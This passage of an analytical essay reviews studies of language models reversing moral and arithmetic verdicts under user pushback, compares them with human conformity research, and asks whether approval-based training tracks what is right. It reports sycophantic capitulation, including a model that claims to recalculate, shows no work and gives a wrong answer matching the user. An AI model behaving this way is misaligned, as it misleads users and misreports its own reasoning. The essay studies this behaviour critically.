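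| Model | Stated opinion, fairly confident | Mild challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 never changed its first answer. GPT-6 Astra, which Huang and Zhang added later, changed its first answer twice in 24,000 replays. Among the other ten models, the three strengths of opinion produced similar rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, and so did the three polite challenges, at 0.88. The average correlation between the rankings from an opinion and a challenge was −0.01. The difference between opinions and challenges also appeared on 80 new accounts with reworded lines.

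This is difficult to explain as a response to evidence. The accounts allow only two verdicts, so a user who thinks "acceptable" is incorrect has implied that the act was wrong. A stated opinion sounds somewhat more confident than a mild challenge and might deserve a larger effect, but that can't explain why two of the Claude models moved more under the challenge. In four of the nine models that opinions affected, greater confidence from the user did not produce a larger effect. Haiku 4.5 moved by 36 points when the user was hesitant and 11 points when the user was certain. A model that weighed opinions as evidence would move more when the user was certain, unless confident users are less often right. The models seem to be reacting partly to how the user phrases the disagreement.

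The correlation between the two kinds of pressure rose to 0.65 when Huang and Zhang asked yes-or-no questions instead of letting the models reply freely. But pressure also made models answer "no" more often to both "was this wrong?" and "was this acceptable?", even though those answers are opposite verdicts. The correlation was 0.34 on the phrasing where this tendency could not inflate it.

Before applying any pressure, Huang and Zhang also asked each model for its verdict on every account 21 times. Where at least four of the 21 answers differed from the majority, a stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger than where all 21 agreed. Warranted revision would also produce some of this difference, because very slight evidence should change the verdict of a judge who is 52% confident but not of one who is 95% confident. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 92 points on the ten accounts where it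 was most divided, but this may reflect only a small change of confidence on each one.

The accounts on which a model always gave the same verdict are better evidence of capitulation. In one, the narrator pours water on someone's open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 called this acceptable 21 times out of 21. When the user said he was fairly confident that it was wrong, Sonnet 5 called it wrong, although it had kept its verdict in the control. If 21 identical answers reflect about 95% confidence, the user would need to be right more than 95% of the time for his opinion alone to justify the switch. Each model had between 175 and 223 of these settled accounts. For the three models that opinions moved most, they made up about half of the total effect, even though the verdict on each was much less likely to flip than on the other accounts.

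### Corrections and capitulations

A flip is easier to classify when somebody knows the right answer. Huang and Zhang therefore repeated the experiment on arithmetic problems. A short program changes a number over many rounds, and the model labels the result as above or below a threshold.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually checked its answer after pushback. It showed written calculations in 15% of control replies but in 70–91% of replies to four of the six polite lines, and about nine in ten of those calculations ended on the correct side. When the user stated an opinion, it dropped wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points. Haiku 4.5 gave way without checking. When the user stated the same opinion, 98% of its replies without visible work changed sides, and it dropped right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. In one case it wrote that it would recalculate, showed no calculation,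 and gave a new wrong number on the user's side of the threshold.

Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, tried to make the same distinction for moral verdicts. They showed thirteen models that accept images a picture of somebody's conduct and asked whether it was morally wrong. They then disagreed with the verdict, whatever it was, and asked again. The pictures came from two collections with agreed moral labels, which the researchers treated as correct. On the first, Moralise, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 2.5% for GPT-4o to 65.6% for InternVL3.5-38B, an open model.

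Some of these flip rates are misleading. GPT-4o's leaves out cases where it declined to give a verdict, which rose from 22% of the Moralise pictures at first to 45% after the user disagreed. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, answered "wrong" to nearly every picture the second time, so its 48% flip rate mostly reflects how many pictures it had first called "not wrong". Rabby and colleagues also did not test asking again without disagreeing, so some verdicts may have changed for reasons other than the user's disagreement.

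The most useful measurement is how often each model abandons its right verdicts and how often it abandons its wrong ones. On Moralise, InternVL3.5-38B abandoned 61% of its right verdicts and 72% of its wrong ones, so it gave way almost regardless of whether it was right. Qwen-VL-Max, a commercial model, abandoned 17% of its right verdicts and 50% of its wrong ones. It is unclear whether it was reconsidering the picture or was just less sure of its mistakes, but its changes were far more often improvements.

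### Which verdict a flip discredits

Let a be the chance that the first verdict is right, e the chance that the model abandons a right verdict under pushback, and c the chance that it abandons a wrong one. If it flips, the chance that the first verdict was right becomes

a·e / (a·e + (1 − a)·c)

If it holds, the same formula applies with 1 − e and 1 − c in place of e and c. The table assumes that a is 70%. The rates for the two named models come from Rabby and colleagues' measurements on Moralise, and the other three rows are invented.

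| Model | Abandons right verdicts | Abandons wrong verdicts | Chance the first verdict was right, after a flip | Chance the first verdict was right, after holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 0% | 0% | no flips | 70% |
| Yields at random | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 61% | 72% | 66% | 76% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 17% | 50% | 44% | 79% |
| Yields more when right | 60% | 40% | 78% | 61% |

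If a model yields at random, a flip is no evidence about whether its first verdict was right, and that verdict is still more likely to be right than its replacement. For Qwen-VL-Max, a flip is evidence against the first verdict, and the second is slightly more likely to be right. A model like the one in the last row abandons right verdicts more often than wrong ones, as Haiku 4.5 did in arithmetic, so a flip is a reason to trust its first verdict. When only two verdicts are possible, a flip cannot show that both are false, but a user who doesn't know which row describes his assistant has little basis for relying on either.

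A flip in a moral case is probably some evidence against the first verdict, because flips are more common where the model is divided, and a divided model is presumably wrong more often. It is rarely much evidence for the second verdict. If the assistant reversed itself only because the brother objected, its new verdict only repeats his opinion and should not make him more confident.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove that people who mistake evidence chosen to fit their beliefs for an independent sample become more certain without getting closer to the truth. They tested this on 557 people who used a chatbot to help them find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 (all three had to be even). When the chatbot gave examples chosen without regard to the person's guess, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those using an ordinary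 GPT-5.1 chatbot. The experiment concerns number rules and people's beliefs, so it supports the point about moral verdicts only by analogy.

The second verdict is more trustworthy when the first was not the model's usual one. A model that gives the same verdict 17 times out of 21 will sometimes start a conversation with the other one. Huang and Zhang replayed these untypical answers with a line opposing them, and nine of ten models abandoned them far more often than in the control, almost regardless of what the line said. The flip then returns the model to its usual verdict, which a user who holds that view would mistake for deference.

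Holding firm doesn't vindicate a verdict either. The model in the first row of the table never yields, so its firmness doesn't change the chance that it is right. Opus 5 was the only one of the ten models that kept even its occasional verdicts under pushback. In the arithmetic experiment, Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a worked solution with one mistake in it, as if it had written the solution itself. The reasoning made it firmer in its error. Under the two challenges tested, it corrected the wrong answer 29 to 41 points less often than when it had only the answer to defend.

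Opus 5's firmness does rebut one charge, that its verdicts merely follow whoever objects. The pushback in these experiments contained no reasons, so Opus 5 was mostly right not to change its verdicts. The experiments did not test whether it would change a moral verdict when given a good reason. Approval-seeking could also explain the firmness if evaluators had begun to penalise caving.

### How a verdict is formed and how it is reported

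The argument from approval is about how a model reaches its verdicts, but a flip happens only after the model has given its first verdict. A dinner guest who says "I suppose you're right" to end an argument may not have changed her mind, and her host could find out by asking her again next week. The brother can run a similar test by starting a new conversation and leaving out his objection. If the assistant blames him again, the flip depended on the objection and did not alter the disposition that produced the first verdict.

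Unlike the guest, who keeps her opinion to herself while she is being polite, the assistant writes each reply from the text of the conversation so far. Its second verdict is a fresh one, on a text that now includes the brother's objection. A flip therefore shows that a user's opinion in the text helps to form the verdict. If the brother had given his opinion in his first message, it might well have shifted the first verdict in the same way. A verdict given before the user hints at a view is less exposed to this influence, though he may hint at one without noticing.

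Huang and Zhang also tested whether a model's stated reasons help it keep its verdict. They replaced the model's first answer with either a bare verdict or a verdict and a rationale that the same model had written. When the model then faced a stated opinion, the rationale reduced flipping by only 3.1 points on average, and by 6.3 points in the five models with the most room to improve. Filler text of the same length, which claimed careful thought but gave no argument, provided much of the same protection. Kahane's exception covers beliefs that good reasons now sustain, however those beliefs arose. These results make it doubtful that written reasons do much to sustain a model's moral verdicts, though they don't show that the reasons are bad.

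Rabby and colleagues propose a procedure that, when a user disagrees, discards the conversation, has the model judge the picture afresh five times, and changes the verdict only if enough of the five judgments agree. This cut InternVL3.5-38B's flip rate on Moralise from 65.6% to 7.0%. In a written dispute, it would also discard any new facts in the objection. The brother could avoid this by adding his mother's plea to the original story, leaving out his opinion of it, and asking again in a new conversation. If the assistant now clears him, and does so again when he repeats the test, the plea has changed the verdict, because the assistant never saw his disagreement.

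## Human social conformity and approval training compared

Suppose a man tells his mother the truth, and three relatives blame him for it over Sunday lunch. His aunt then says that she blames him too. She may have taken their agreement as a sign that he was wrong, or she may have wanted to avoid an argument. Psychologists have studied both kinds of conformity since the 1950s, and some philosophers see such influences as a reason to distrust human moral intuitions. An assistant differs from the aunt in that the man can start a new conversation with it.

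### Two reasons to follow a majority

Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named two kinds of social influence in 1955. Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024) summarise the distinction in *Moral conformity in a digital world*. Under normative influence, people go along with a group because they want to fit in and win its approval. Under informational influence, they go along because they are unsure and think the group understands the situation better.

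In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated that answer on about a third of these trials. *Online Moral Conformity* (Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn, 2023) reports that most of them told Asch afterwards that they thought they must have misread the lines or did not want to seem out of step. OpenStax's textbook chapter *Conformity, Compliance, and Obedience* says that people conform less when they can answer privately, which suggests that part of the effect is only for show.

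Normative influence looks off-track in Kahane's sense. An aunt who wants a quiet lunch will agree with her relatives whatever they think, whether or not they are good judges. An aunt who treats their opinions as evidence will also be wrong when they are wrong, but she has a reason to give those opinions less weight if she learns that all three relatives heard the story from the brother's sister.

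Suppose the aunt is 90% sure that the brother did nothing wrong, and three relatives, each right about family quarrels 70% of the time, independently conclude that he did. Their opinions divide her odds by (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7, so her confidence should fall to 41% and she should change her mind. If the second and third relatives merely repeated the first, her confidence should fall only to 79%. Someone 99.9% sure of the length of a line should still be 98.7% sure after hearing three independent opposing opinions of the same quality. A majority can therefore be a good reason to change one's answer about a moral dilemma, but not about Asch's lines.

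### Majorities and moral verdicts in the laboratory

Kundu and Cummins (2013) replaced the lines in Asch's conformity experiment with moral dilemmas, which 33 students judged in the company of actors. The actors shifted the students' judgments both of acts people usually allow and of acts people usually condemn. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) lists this as a strong conformity effect.

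Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues ran a larger version by video call. In it, 120 adults answered moral dilemmas aloud, either alone, as a control group, or after four actors posing as participants. On eight dilemmas, all four actors gave the answer that most people in earlier studies had rejected. In one of these, a doctor could save five patients by taking the organs of a healthy young man, who would die. Nobody in the control group accepted this, but 15% of those who had heard the actors approve it did.

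The group's effect was statistically significant on four of the eight dilemmas and was in the expected direction on all eight. Calculated from the published proportions, the effect looks more uniform. If nobody moved away from the actors' answers, between 14% and 21% of the people who would otherwise have disagreed with the actors went along with them on each dilemma. The researchers did not ask participants for their private opinions, so they can't say how many of these people were persuaded.

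Other experimenters left out the group and told participants how many people had chosen each answer. In *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, Bostyn and Roets (2017) used trolley-type dilemmas and found that participants followed deontological majorities but not majorities that accepted the harmful act for its results. They thought that participants were shifting their answers strategically. Hennig and Rebholz (2022) object in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research* that Bostyn and Roets had not recorded participants' opinions before showing them the majority's. They planned a repeat in which 720 British adults would judge every dilemma before and after seeing the majority's opinion.

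The asymmetry may not be stable in human judgment. In *An Experimental Analysis of Moral Conformity*, Fedorov (2024) told Russian participants that 75–85% of people had given one answer or the other. In his first two experiments, with 72 and 130 people, the asymmetry was reversed, and majorities that accepted the harmful act had more influence. In a third, with different dilemmas and a different design, both kinds of majority had an effect. In *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory collected participants' ratings before and after they saw other people's. Participants with utilitarian leanings conformed more often and to a greater degree than those with deontological leanings.

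Reasons seem to add to the effect of numbers. Fedorov describes a 2017 experiment, one of the first on moral conformity online, in which reasoned arguments for a majority's view influenced people more than emotional ones. Participants who saw only a number rated how wrong it was for a family to eat its dead pet dog, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 7.1 among those who read that 58 earlier participants condemned it, and 5.8 among those who read that 58 accepted it. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no number. Participants answered the online survey alone, so they had little approval to win, and informational influence is a likelier explanation than approval-seeking.

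Bocian and colleagues asked 103 students at a Polish university to judge, at home, whether the people in 20 short stories were mainly good or mainly bad. In one story, a woman spanks her child with a spatula for getting bad grades. About two weeks later, each student judged the same people again in a room with three actors, who always gave the opposite of the student's private answer. The students switched to the actors' verdict 43% of the time. In a second experiment, 138 British students wore virtual-reality headsets and answered after three avatars. They switched 30% of the time when they believed people controlled the avatars and 26% when they believed an AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant.

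These rates probably overstate conformity. There was no control group, and the actors opposed whatever the student had said, so every spontaneous change of mind counted as conformity. The researchers had also chosen stories of middling wrongness, on which people are likely to change their minds. Their significance test compares switches from good to bad with switches from bad to good, so it can miss conformity when the two are equally common. For example, more than half the Polish students changed their verdict on a cheerleader who booed her own school's team, but the test found no significant effect. If spontaneous changes were equally common in the two samples, they can't explain the gap of about 15 points between students in the room and students wearing headsets.

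Bocian and colleagues think participants probably followed the AI-run avatars because they took the group to be better informed, rather than because they wanted to be accepted. But without a control like Huang and Zhang's, it is unclear how much of the 26% needs explaining.

### Moral conviction and resistance

The most direct test of whether people conform less on moral questions than on visual ones was done with children. Capuano and Chekroun report that Kim and colleagues (2016) put 132 four-year-olds through a version of Asch's procedure. The children conformed equally often on moral and visual questions, and more often on questions about social conventions.

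Comparing experiments on adults gives the idea a little support. In the video-call experiment, at most about a fifth of those who would have disagreed gave way, whereas participants conformed in a third of trials in Asch's work, and a recent replication of the line experiment again found 33%. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people tend to conform more on complex questions. But the video-call and line experiments also differ in the number of actors and in whether the participants met in person. Dolan (2023) reports in *Scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* that group pressure also influences political opinions.

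There is better evidence that people resist social pressure more when they hold a moral view strongly. Aramovich and colleagues (2012) had 170 students discuss torture in an online chat. Students whose position was a matter of moral conviction resisted the majority more, both in public and in private. The majority still influenced the opinions that the other students gave after the discussion, so their conformity was not only public. The first experiment by Bocian and colleagues is compatible with this, since students switched less often when the story involved harm (32%) than when it involved unfairness (52%).

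Studies disagree about whether moral judgments resist social pressure better than judgments about conventions. Lisciandra and colleagues (2013) found that people conformed less on moral norms than on norms of decency and social convention. In a poster, Alshaalan reports that British adults conformed least on conventions and Kuwaiti adults conformed equally on all three.

### Conformity and reputation in the case against intuitions

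In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick warned that an opinion can come to seem self-evident just because people hear it often. He thought careful reflection could remove this false appearance, and he required such reflection for any supposed moral axiom. He also worried that authority and tradition can, less visibly, train people to accept common assumptions that nobody has justified.

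Sidgwick used the warning as a filter for moral intuitions, and he thought a few abstract principles passed it. He also held that people should become less confident when an equally good judge disagrees with them, so he had no objection to learning from others. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, he accepted informational influence, but he distrusted influence that people don't notice.

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people find reasons for them afterwards. His model includes social persuasion, in which the judgments of friends and allies can directly influence a person's own judgment, even if they give no reasons. This influence often reaches what the person privately thinks. Haidt says his model describes how people judge, not how they ought to, so he draws no debunking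 conclusion.

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) suggest that deontological intuitions became common through evolution because people who had them were more often chosen as partners. Participants in their experiments saw people who refused to sacrifice one person for several others as more moral and more trustworthy than people who would make the sacrifice. They also preferred the refusers as partners and trusted them with more money in economic games. This explanation of why the intuitions spread leaves open whether they are true.

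A debunker can argue from this that people find it wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five partly because this reaction made their ancestors attractive as partners. On this view, attracting partners depends on looking trustworthy, which has nothing to do with whether pushing is wrong, so the intuition is no evidence that it is. But the two may be connected, because a person who won't sacrifice a friend when the numbers favour it is trustworthy for a reason that may also be part of what makes the refusal right. The experiments on majorities don't help the debunker much either. If a wish to look principled explained why Bostyn and Roets's participants followed only deontological majorities, it is unclear why Fedorov's Russian participants did the reverse.

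In *Moral Intuitionism Meets Empirical Psychology* (2006), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that partiality, emotion, the order and wording of questions, and disreputable origins all distort moral beliefs. He draws the sceptical conclusion that nobody who knows this should rely on a moral intuition without independent confirmation. His conclusion leaves room for moral beliefs that people can support in other ways, and it is close to the third premise of the argument from approval.

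### Peer pressure on language models

Wang and Koch's experiments on models borrow their designs from this research on people. The experiment on distant views described earlier was one of three, which together covered eight models and 78 moral dilemmas. Wang and Koch recorded the probability that a model gave to each point on the seven-point scale, so they could detect a loss of confidence even when the answer stayed the same.

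Psychologists have long reported that people accept views close to their own and reject those beyond a certain distance. Wang and Koch found a similar limit in language models, most clearly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 157 trials with an argument for a position four or more points from its own, it never adopted that position, though its average answer still moved slightly toward it. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 moved more in response to arguments for distant positions. Such positions may be harder to argue for, so Wang and Koch had another model rate the quality of all 546 arguments. Allowing for quality changed the effect of distance by 3–19%, depending on the model. The pattern mostly disappeared on 17 factual questions, but that is too few to show that it is specific to moral questions.

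Wang and Koch took a position that the model had not favoured and described it as the model's own previous answer, the user's, or another AI's. GPT-4o gave this position more probability than its original favourite in 91% of trials when it was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44% when attributed to the user, and 17% when attributed to another AI. In the five newer models, the gap between the "own answer" and "another AI" conditions was only 5 to 27 percentage points. They traced the effect to the single word "your".

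If approval-seeking were the main cause, the user's position should have had the most influence. It had more influence than another AI's position, which is compatible with approval-seeking, but less than a position the model supposedly already held. People often stick to positions they have stated, and the same habit can lead a model to resist the user. After Wang and Koch argued for the model's original view, seven of the eight models still preferred the planted position in 26–47% of the trials in which they had adopted it. The eighth, the small Qwen-2.5, did so in 86%.

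In the third experiment, a model gave its judgment, read arguments from three peers and judged again. The peers were copies of the same model, arguing for positions assigned by the experimenters. Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, the two weakest models, lost confidence in their first answers steadily as more peers opposed them. The five stronger models became more confident even when two of the three peers disagreed with them. Three of these five were more confident when one peer agreed with them than when all three did. When all three peers disagreed, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max lost confidence, but DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini did not. The probability of the first answer ended up below 50% in 41.5% of trials for the stronger models and 91.5% for the weaker ones.

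This resembles Asch's finding that conformity nearly vanishes when one other person breaks with the majority. Wang and Koch conclude that the patterns appear "inherited rather than rational", since closeness, ownership and headcount are not evidence. That is too strong. Headcount is evidence if the people counted are independent, as the aunt's relatives might be. A previous answer may sum up earlier thinking, and an extreme position may deserve doubt because it conflicts with many of one's other beliefs. Better evidence of irrationality is that some models grew more confident when two of three peers opposed them than when all three agreed with them, although more support should, if anything, raise confidence.

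All eight models were finished products, so the experiments can't show whether the patterns came from human text, preference training or both. Huang and Cai found that most of their models yielded to users before any preference training, so some of this conformity plausibly comes from human writing. Raters may add more, since a rater who prefers the verdict her friends would approve of passes their influence on to the model.

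### Where the analogy holds

In the table, "approval training" is the part of preference training in which approval decides which answers become more likely.

| | A person under group pressure | A model after approval training |
|---|---|---|
| Role of approval | Often a goal at the moment of speaking | The criterion by which training selected its habits |
| Period | From early childhood, and still continuing | During training, in most cases |
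| Source of pressure | People she knows, who often disagree with each other | Raters or an AI grader, who usually don't know the user |
| Other sources of judgment | Her private opinion, and her experience of the people involved | The text it learned from, and what the user writes |
| Spread of mistakes | Partly different from person to person | Largely the same in every conversation |

Capuano and Chekroun describe an experiment in which vegetarians and vegans avoided signing a petition for vegan options after a majority had refused to. They presumably still favoured vegan food, so the majority changed only their behaviour. Similarly, if the aunt hides her opinion to keep lunch quiet, the brother can telephone her on Monday, when she has less reason to hide it.

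The remedy doesn't work for approval training, because there may be no separate private verdict to ask for. The model need not aim at approval, since a trained habit can operate without any representation of a rater or a wish to please one. The nearest human parallel is Everett, Pizarro and Crockett's account. A person whose intuitions became common through partner choice isn't trying to look trustworthy when she refuses to push the man. She sincerely thinks it wrong, and she would say so even without an audience. Capuano and Chekroun also mention an experiment by Ivanchei and colleagues (2019) which suggests that something like this happens within one lifetime. Participants who rated the attractiveness of faces in photographs picked up a pattern of ratings, and it altered their own standards as well as their answers.

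Where approval training settled a verdict, it is therefore a stronger reason for distrust than group pressure. Group pressure may cast doubt only on what the aunt said at lunch, leaving the opinion she actually holds as reliable as before. If raters' preferences led an assistant to call the lie a kindness, it will probably give the same verdict in a new conversation where no one has stated an opinion.

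The assistant has an advantage over the aunt because it has nothing to lose by its answer, while she will see the same relatives next Sunday. Children are sensitive to other people's evaluation by the age of two, and the pressure depends on who is watching. Fedorov describes studies by the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who gave schoolchildren moral dilemmas after telling them that either adults or their classmates would see the results. Soviet children kept closer to adult morality, especially when they expected classmates to see their answers, while American children became more willing to choose disapproved acts when they expected classmates to see theirs. An assistant usually has no such audience when it answers the brother, unless the company trains on users' ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

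People who change their audience may also discover what the old one had taught them. The aunt might move to another town and find that her new neighbours think differently about dementia, or she might read Sidgwick. She can also see the results of her advice. If she advises the brother to tell the truth and his mother weeps every evening for a month, that counts against the advice, however many relatives approved of it. Raters judge a reply when they read it and rarely learn what happened to anyone who followed it. Their approval is therefore a worse basis for learning moral judgment than ordinary life, in which people see consequences as well as disapproval.

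How much approval-seeking counts against a verdict depends on what else contributed to it. The model has no memories of the mother, but it learned from a great deal of writing by people who cared for someone like her. Where nearly all of that writing agrees, the case against the model's verdict is weaker than the case against the verdict of an aunt who adopted the view of the others at the table. Neither the model nor the aunt can tell by introspection how far approval influenced their verdict. Studies by Pronin and colleagues (2007) found that people think they conform less than others do, and a model's account of its reasons is no more reliable.

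People's mistakes are also easier to average out. Suppose each of the brother's friends would misjudge a quarrel like his 30% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of eleven friends would be wrong only about 8% of the time. Eleven people who ask one assistant about the same quarrel get little of this protection, because its habits from training tend to mislead them all in the same way. Friends are never fully independent, and Sidgwick worried that a whole society can come to share a mistake just because it is repeated. But the brother can look for a friend who grew up somewhere else, and he can usually find a relative who disagrees with the aunt.

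## Does approval track what is right?

Premise 2 of the argument from approval is that approval is off-track, meaning it is not suitably connected with moral truth. To test this, an experimenter needs a way to tell right verdicts from wrong ones that does not depend on the raters' preferences. Researchers have mostly relied on the judgment of people outside the dispute, or on cases where users are factually mistaken.

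### When the user is in the wrong

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American participants and preregistered analyses. In two of the experiments, a total of 1,605 people each imagined being the writer of one of four posts from r/AmITheAsshole. The forum's readers had judged the writer at fault, but the participants did not know this. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed the writer's conduct or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own, over eight turns, with a model set up either to affirm them or to disapprove.

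Participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming model's competence and integrity more, and were more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair" when it was only echoing their own view. The affirming replies made them 25–62% more convinced that they were in the right, depending on the experiment, and less willing to apologise or make amends. In their letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

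These results show that people can approve of a wrong verdict and think it is fair. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose four stories in which the writer was at fault. In the live chats, nobody had established who was to blame, so some of the participants who were affirmed may have been in the right. The forum's verdict is also a form of approval, since readers arrive at it by voting. The experiments therefore compare approval from the person whose conduct is in question with approval from people who have nothing at stake.

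They also don't compare how often a rater prefers the affirming answer when the user is right (s) with how often she prefers it when the user is wrong (t), which is the comparison that matters most for premise 2. If a share u of users are right, she prefers the correct answer in a share u·s + (1 − u)(1 − t) of cases. If 80% of users are right and s and t are both 60%, she picks the correct answer 56% of the time. That is better than chance, even though her preference doesn't depend on whether the user is right. Her preference for the affirming answer is evidence that the user is right only to the extent that s is larger than t.

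### What the early preference data rewarded

Sharma and colleagues looked for these influences in HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowd-workers' choices between paired responses that Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used the features to predict the workers' choices. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large preference model trained on the same data.

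Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose a response if it was truthful, and also if it matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, so the raters were responding to many things at once.

In another experiment, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions, and crowd-workers chose between a persuasive reply that agreed with the user and a reply that corrected and explained the mistake. The workers were not the user and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, was more easily misled. It scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions,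 and above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time on the hardest ones. The bare correction was just as true as the explained one, so much of the score must have depended on how the reply was written.

These models are long out of date, and the mistakes were factual. But a rater choosing between two verdicts on the evening lie is in much the same position as a worker facing the hardest misconceptions, because she can't look up the answer and both replies may be well written.

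### Who is asked, and in what role

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, begin by noting that agreeing with a user is often correct. They re-examined three sets of human preferences. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who put their own questions to two models and compare the answers. The crowd-workers behind HH-RLHF chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment asked people in five countries to choose among four answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced that dataset, explains that its developers sampled four answers that differed from one another because a model's default answers tend to be alike.

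A language model graded each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and gave the user's claims labels such as valid, invalid or contested. The margin is the share of comparisons in which the more validating response was preferred, minus the share in which the less validating response was preferred.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
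| All comparisons | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Low stakes | +12.5% | +7.8% | +1.0% |
| High stakes | +2.9% | +16.3% | +1.8% |

If raters tracked the truth well, the margin would be clearly positive for valid claims and negative for invalid ones. HH-RLHF and Community Alignment lean that way, since their margins are lower for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Chatbot Arena leans the other way, since its voters liked validation most when the user was wrong about something in a moral conversation.

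The grader applied "invalid" only to claims that evidence refutes, and put claims resting on values or faith in a separate category. Each conversation took the label of its worst claim and could count under several topics, so the false claim in an "invalid moral" conversation may not be the moral one. The row is closer to a test of whether raters prefer correction when somebody reasons about a moral matter from a false belief. For example, the brother's message would belong there if he wrote that people with dementia always remember bad news by morning and concluded that he had to tell his mother the truth.

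The role of the rater may explain part of the contrast. A Chatbot Arena voter is often judging a reply to her own problem, and Rawls's conditions for considered judgments exclude judgments by people with a personal interest in the outcome. The stakes figures fit this explanation, since real users became keener on validation as the stakes rose, while people pretending to be the user became less keen. But overall, the pretend users liked validation at least as much as the real ones, so personal interest can't fully explain the contrast.

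The datasets also differ in ways unrelated to role. Among comparisons where one answer was more validating, that answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. So the higher number of ties in Community Alignment doesn't fully explain its small margin. Language doesn't explain it either, since the margin was +0.7% among its English conversations. The questions people chose to ask and the way its developers sampled the answers could both matter.

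The smaller figures could be due to chance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report only that each of these groups contains more than 100 comparisons, and in a group close to that size, a margin of −2.3% would be well within chance. When they used two other models as graders, the overall margins remained positive in all three datasets. But any two graders agreed on which response was more validating, or that neither was, only 54–61% of the time.

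There is no single answer to whether human raters reward flattery. A developer who collects thumbs-up clicks from people discussing their own quarrels will probably get a different moral signal from one who asks strangers to rate the same replies. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for some training data than for others.

### Approval from written standards

An AI grader has no personal stake in a dispute, but its judgments depend on the instructions it is given. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 attractive values, such as empathy, courtesy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers also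 used an opposite rubric that put accuracy or candour first.

They then trained a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, under each rubric. For each prompt, the model produced eight answers, the grader scored them, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, they tested the models on messages written to tempt a model into endorsing a false, harmful or distorted claim. Models trained under the rubrics for the attractive values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, against 36.9% under the opposite rubrics and 37.9% under a neutral one. For all 20 values, the rate was higher under the attractive value's rubric than under its opposite, and the gap was still growing when training stopped.

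The effect is small, and the researchers had picked these values because another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, expected them to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, the gap went in either direction. Rubrics for "realistic expectations" and "clinical precision" reduced inappropriate agreement. So replacing human raters with an AI grader doesn't by itself determine whether approval tracks what is right. That depends on whether the rubric describes a good moral answer or merely a pleasant one, and a rubric that claims to describe good moral answers can actually describe pleasant ones.

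A developer can also make a model sycophantic before anyone scores its answers. Yang and colleagues tested three open models and found that, by the end of supervised fine-tuning, each already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it had after preference training. Supervised fine-tuning uses example conversations that somebody selected, which is approval in a looser sense.

### Could approval make a verdict right?

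If approval made a verdict right, rather than being only a sign that it is right, premise 2 would be false by definition. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. On the second option, the gods can't be mistaken about piety.

Few people would accept the same claim about raters, that their approval makes a verdict right. Socrates points out that the gods disagree, so the same act would be both pious and impious. Raters disagree too, so validating a user's false belief would be right among Chatbot Arena voters and wrong among the people who contributed to Community Alignment. A developer could also change what was right by recruiting different raters. A conscientious rater who chooses the answer that tells the woman to stop lying does so because she thinks the lie is already wrong.

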